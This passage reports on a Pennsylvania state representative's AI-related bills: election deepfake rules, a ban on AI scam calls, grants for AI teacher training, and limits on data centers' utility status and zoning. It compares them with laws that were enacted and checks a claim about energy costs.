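Besides the disclosure bill, Pielli has backed measures on election deepfakes, AI scam calls, teacher training and data centers. At least two of them passed the House, but none appears to have become law. Two laws that senators sponsored, on telemarketing and digital forgery, address some of the same issues.

### Election deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI that falsely shows a real person saying or doing something. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, a robocall with a fake Joe Biden voice encouraged residents not to vote. The man behind the call was acquitted of the most serious charges, but the telecom company that carried the calls agreed to pay a $1 million fine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania's House passed a bill to bar AI deepfakes in election campaigns*.

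Pielli joined his first bill on the subject, House Bill 2353, in June 2024. Rep. Bob Merski, an Erie Democrat, introduced it with Pielli and three others, one of them a Republican, according to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *Merski bill would ban misuse of artificial intelligence in campaigns*. The bill lapsed at the end of that session.

Rep. Tarik Khan, a Philadelphia Democrat, led the next attempt, House Bill 811, in March 2025. Pielli called himself "one of the co-prime sponsors", and the bill lists him fifth among its sponsors. It is unclear how much of the bill he wrote.

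The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 811* (2025) applied to campaign ads in the 90 days before an election. It covered candidates, parties, political committees, companies, other organizations and foreign governments, and people working for them or acting at their request. Any of these could have been liable for "knowingly and intentionally" distributing an ad with a deepfake of a candidate.

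In the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *House approves bill to forbid deepfake use in PA campaigns*, Pielli said the bill would prohibit impersonations made without consent and "with the intent to unduly influence the outcome of the election". Under the bill's text, however, a candidate would have had to show that the advertiser knowingly distributed the fake, but probably not that the advertiser meant to influence the election. Consent was a defense, but the advertiser would have had to prove the candidate gave it expressly and in writing.

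The bill would also have allowed labeled deepfakes, much as Pielli's advertising bill allowed labeled AI content. The label had to state that the ad showed speech or conduct that did not occur. On a video, it had to stay on screen throughout and be read aloud at the beginning and end. The file also had to include a tamper-evident record of who created and edited the deepfake.

Only a candidate could have sued. A court could have awarded punitive damages and legal costs, and ordered the ad's removal while the case was pending. The removal order might have mattered more than the money, since an election can end long before a trial.

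The civil penalties were large, though. A court could have imposed up to $15,000 for each day an ad ran in a municipal race, $50,000 in a state race and $250,000 in a federal one. Political action committees that make only independent expenditures, often called super PACs, would have faced double those amounts. A super PAC that ran a deepfake against a state House candidate for ten days could have owed up to $1 million.

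### Free speech and the limits of House Bill 811

Eisenstadt (2025) reports in *Creating deepfakes with malicious intent will soon be a crime in Pennsylvania* that a 2021 Pennsylvania bill against deepfakes in political ads met free speech objections. Merski answered in 2024 that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud and that his bill applied only for 90 days before an election. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because lying about an opponent is not by itself fraud in the usual legal sense, which requires a victim who relied on the lie and lost something. His bill's labeling rule is probably a better defense, because it let a campaign publish a deepfake as long as it told viewers what they were seeing.

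The bill's treatment of parody was harder to defend, because it exempted parody that depended on a person's skill at impersonation but not parody that depended on technology. A campaign would have needed a label if it imitated the governor with a convincing AI voice, but not if it hired an actor to perform the same script.

Others thought the bill did too little. Rep. Paul Takac, a Centre County Democrat who supported it, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the danger "does not just exist 90 days prior to an election" and doesn't end on election night. He also wanted the law to apply to people with no direct tie to a campaign. As written, the bill would probably not have covered someone who made a fake video alone and posted it for free.

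House Bill 811's definition of a deepfake also covered only realistic depictions of speech or conduct that never happened, so it might not have applied to an ad that used AI audio to repeat a candidate's real statements in Pennsylvania. A Democratic donor ran ads of this kind in North Carolina in 2024, using an AI copy of Republican candidate Mark Robinson's voice to repeat things he had actually said.

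Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, considered the bill similar to other states' laws, which she thought had helped deter campaigns from using deepfakes. She also warned that too much alarm about them could help politicians dismiss real footage as fake.

The House passed the bill unanimously on 23 June 2025. It went the next day to the Senate Communications and Technology Committee, where both of Pielli's disclosure bills also stalled. LegiList's *HB 811* shows no later action, and the bill almost certainly lapsed in November 2026.

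Two weeks after the House vote, Governor Shapiro signed a different deepfake bill, by Senators Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican, and John Kane, a Democrat. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) created the crime of digital forgery. It covers anyone who makes a digital likeness of a real person without consent and passes it off as genuine, with intent to defraud or injure, according to Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *PA House Passes Sens. Pennycuick, Kane Bill Targeting Rise of Deepfake Scams*. The law applies year-round and outside campaigns, so it could apply to the lone video maker whom House Bill 811 left out. But a prosecutor has to bring the case and prove that intent, whereas House Bill 811 would have let the candidate sue directly.

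### AI scam calls

Pielli was the prime sponsor of House Bill 2255, which he announced in March 2026. He said AI lets scammers "have conversations instead of using prerecorded lines", copy human voices and display false caller ID numbers. According to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus (2026), his bill would have expanded the Telemarketer Registration Act, the 1996 law behind the state's do-not-call list.

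The ban seems to have covered much more than scams. According to the summary in LegiPlex's *Pennsylvania House Bill HB2255*, telemarketers could not have used AI to place calls, choose numbers, imitate voices, disguise a call's origin or talk with consumers. Repeat violations could have brought civil penalties of up to $100,000. On that reading, a roofing company that used an AI voice for sales calls would have broken the law even if the voice disclosed that it was AI and made only true claims. Pielli's disclosure bills, by contrast, would have allowed labeled AI content.

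FastDemocracy lists 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, including Joe Ciresi, who chairs the House Communications and Technology Committee. The bill went to his committee on 3 March, but the committee apparently never voted on it.

The most likely reason is that the legislature was already considering a broader update of the same law. Senator Michele Brooks, a Republican, sponsored Senate Bill 992, which both chambers passed unanimously on 12 July. Shapiro signed it on 20 July as Act 47 of 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Pennsylvania Strengthens Telemarketing Protections* (2026).

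Act 47 allows honest uses of AI, but telemarketers may not use AI-generated messages to mislead consumers or falsify their caller ID, and they need written consent before they place robocalls. The law also covers texts and voicemails, and companies can be liable for their contractors' calls. Penalties per violation match the consumer protection law's maximums of $1,000 and $3,000, and consumers can also sue under that law, according to The National Law Review's *PENNSYLVANIA SB 992* (2026).

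The new law therefore covers most of what Pielli described in March. His bill had a higher maximum penalty, but penalties under Act 47, at $1,000 a call, reach $100,000 after 100 calls. Neither the bill nor the law does much about scammers the state can't find, including those operating from abroad.

### Training teachers to use AI

On 6 October 2026, the House Education Committee approved Pielli's bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Professional Development Grant Program. Professional development is training for working teachers. The bill's number and the program's expected cost are unclear, as is whether schools, universities or other organizations would have received the grants.

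Pielli said that schools were struggling with how to handle AI in the classroom and that it could help "if incorporated correctly". According to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *News Center* (2026), he was less interested in speeding up lesson planning than in having teachers who could use AI to engage their students without depending on it.

Many children have used AI before they start school. David Touretzky, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who promotes AI education, said in City & State PA's *As AI enters Pennsylvania classrooms, teachers and students face a learning curve* (2025) that by kindergarten they have "already spent two years talking to Alexa". That is a reason to train teachers, but it doesn't show which training works. Pielli's goal would also be hard to measure, because a district can count workshop attendance far more easily than it can tell whether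 teachers have become too dependent on AI.

The bill cleared committee almost three months after the legislature finished the year's budget and less than eight weeks before the session ended, so it almost certainly lapsed.

### Data centers and local zoning

The House passed a data center bill by Pielli on 19 October 2026. Its number, exact terms and vote count are unclear, but he presented it as protecting local control over land. According to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *News Center* (2026), he said that if data centers became public utilities, they would be "digital dictators" that could override municipal zoning.

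A public utility, such as an electric or water company, needs a certificate from the state's Public Utility Commission. In return for serving the public, it can take private land in exchange for compensation (eminent domain) and ask the commission to exempt a building from local zoning. These powers help a company run a power line through dozens of towns, but a data center would use them to serve its own business customers.

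Senator Katie Muth, a Chester County Democrat, had proposed in May to bar data centers from getting such a certificate, according to Food & Water Watch's *PA Sen. Muth Announces Bill To Block Data Center Utility Status* (2026). Pielli's bill probably had the same aim. It may have been mostly a precaution, since a company that doesn't serve the general public would have trouble qualifying as a utility anyway.

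Another proposal, Senate Bill 939, threatened local zoning more directly. It would have overridden some local rules for large data centers, according to the Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Uniformity vs. Authority*. Supporters of such bills argue that differing local rules delay or discourage projects worth billions of dollars. Denying data centers utility status would not have stopped the legislature from overriding zoning this way.

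Pielli also cosponsored House Bill 2496, which would have let municipalities stop processing data center applications for up to 180 days while they rewrote their zoning. Under existing law, a municipality must first declare its own ordinance invalid to get time for a rewrite, and a developer can still get around the process by filing early. According to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus, Pielli said that data centers should not spread faster than local zoning could safely handle. The House passed the bill 201 to 1 in June, according to *Data Center Moratorium, Framework Bills Voted Out Of PA House* (2026).

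The Senate was less interested. As of May, it had not voted on any of the House's data center bills, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. Pielli's October bill reached it with six weeks left in the session and almost certainly lapsed. The issue remained live in the fall campaign, when candidates were promising moratoriums, zoning rules and protection from higher electric bills, according to Johansson (2026), in *Can state lawmakers control the data center boom in Southwestern Pennsylvania?*

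### Did energy costs rise by 70 percent?

Pielli argued for the bill by saying Pennsylvania's energy costs had risen more than 70 percent since 2020, "when data centers started to be constructed". He didn't say whether he meant household bills, the price of electricity or something else.

The 70 percent figure is possible but looks high if he meant electric bills. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Data Center Regulation (Or Not) in Pennsylvania* (2026) puts the increase in bills since 2024 at 20.6 percent. For bills to have risen 70 percent since 2020, they would have had to rise 41 percent between 2020 and 2024. More than half of the total increase would then have come before the latest surge in data center proposals.

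The timing also doesn't show that data centers caused the increase. Pennsylvania had data centers well before 2020, and fuel prices jumped in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The industry denies responsibility for higher bills, according to *Pennsylvania Activists Urge Lawmakers to Help Curb Soaring Electric Bills* (Hurdle, 2026).

Pielli's warning that the problem will get worse has better support. According to the House Democrats' summary, the Public Utility Commission warned in September that demand from AI data centers could make blackouts and other grid failures six times worse by 2030 than the regional grid operator's planning standard. Pielli also cited estimates of up to 130 active data centers, with 55 more on the way. A state commission report put the number of active centers at 101, according to City & State PA's *PA House lawmakers approve data center regulation bill* (2026).

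Rules about utility status would affect electric bills only indirectly, by making some data centers harder to build. House Bill 1667, which the House passed the same day, would have addressed costs more directly by charging data centers a fee on their electricity use and using the money for rebates on household bills.

### Frontier models and federal limits

Also on 19 October, the House Communications and Technology Committee held a hearing on two bills about safety practices for "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems. It is unclear whether Pielli sponsored either bill or spoke about them.

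His position on federal limits to state AI laws is also unclear. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a spending bill. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the moratorium would not have affected state laws already in force. House Bill 811 and Pielli's disclosure bill were still pending at the time, so the moratorium could have blocked both.
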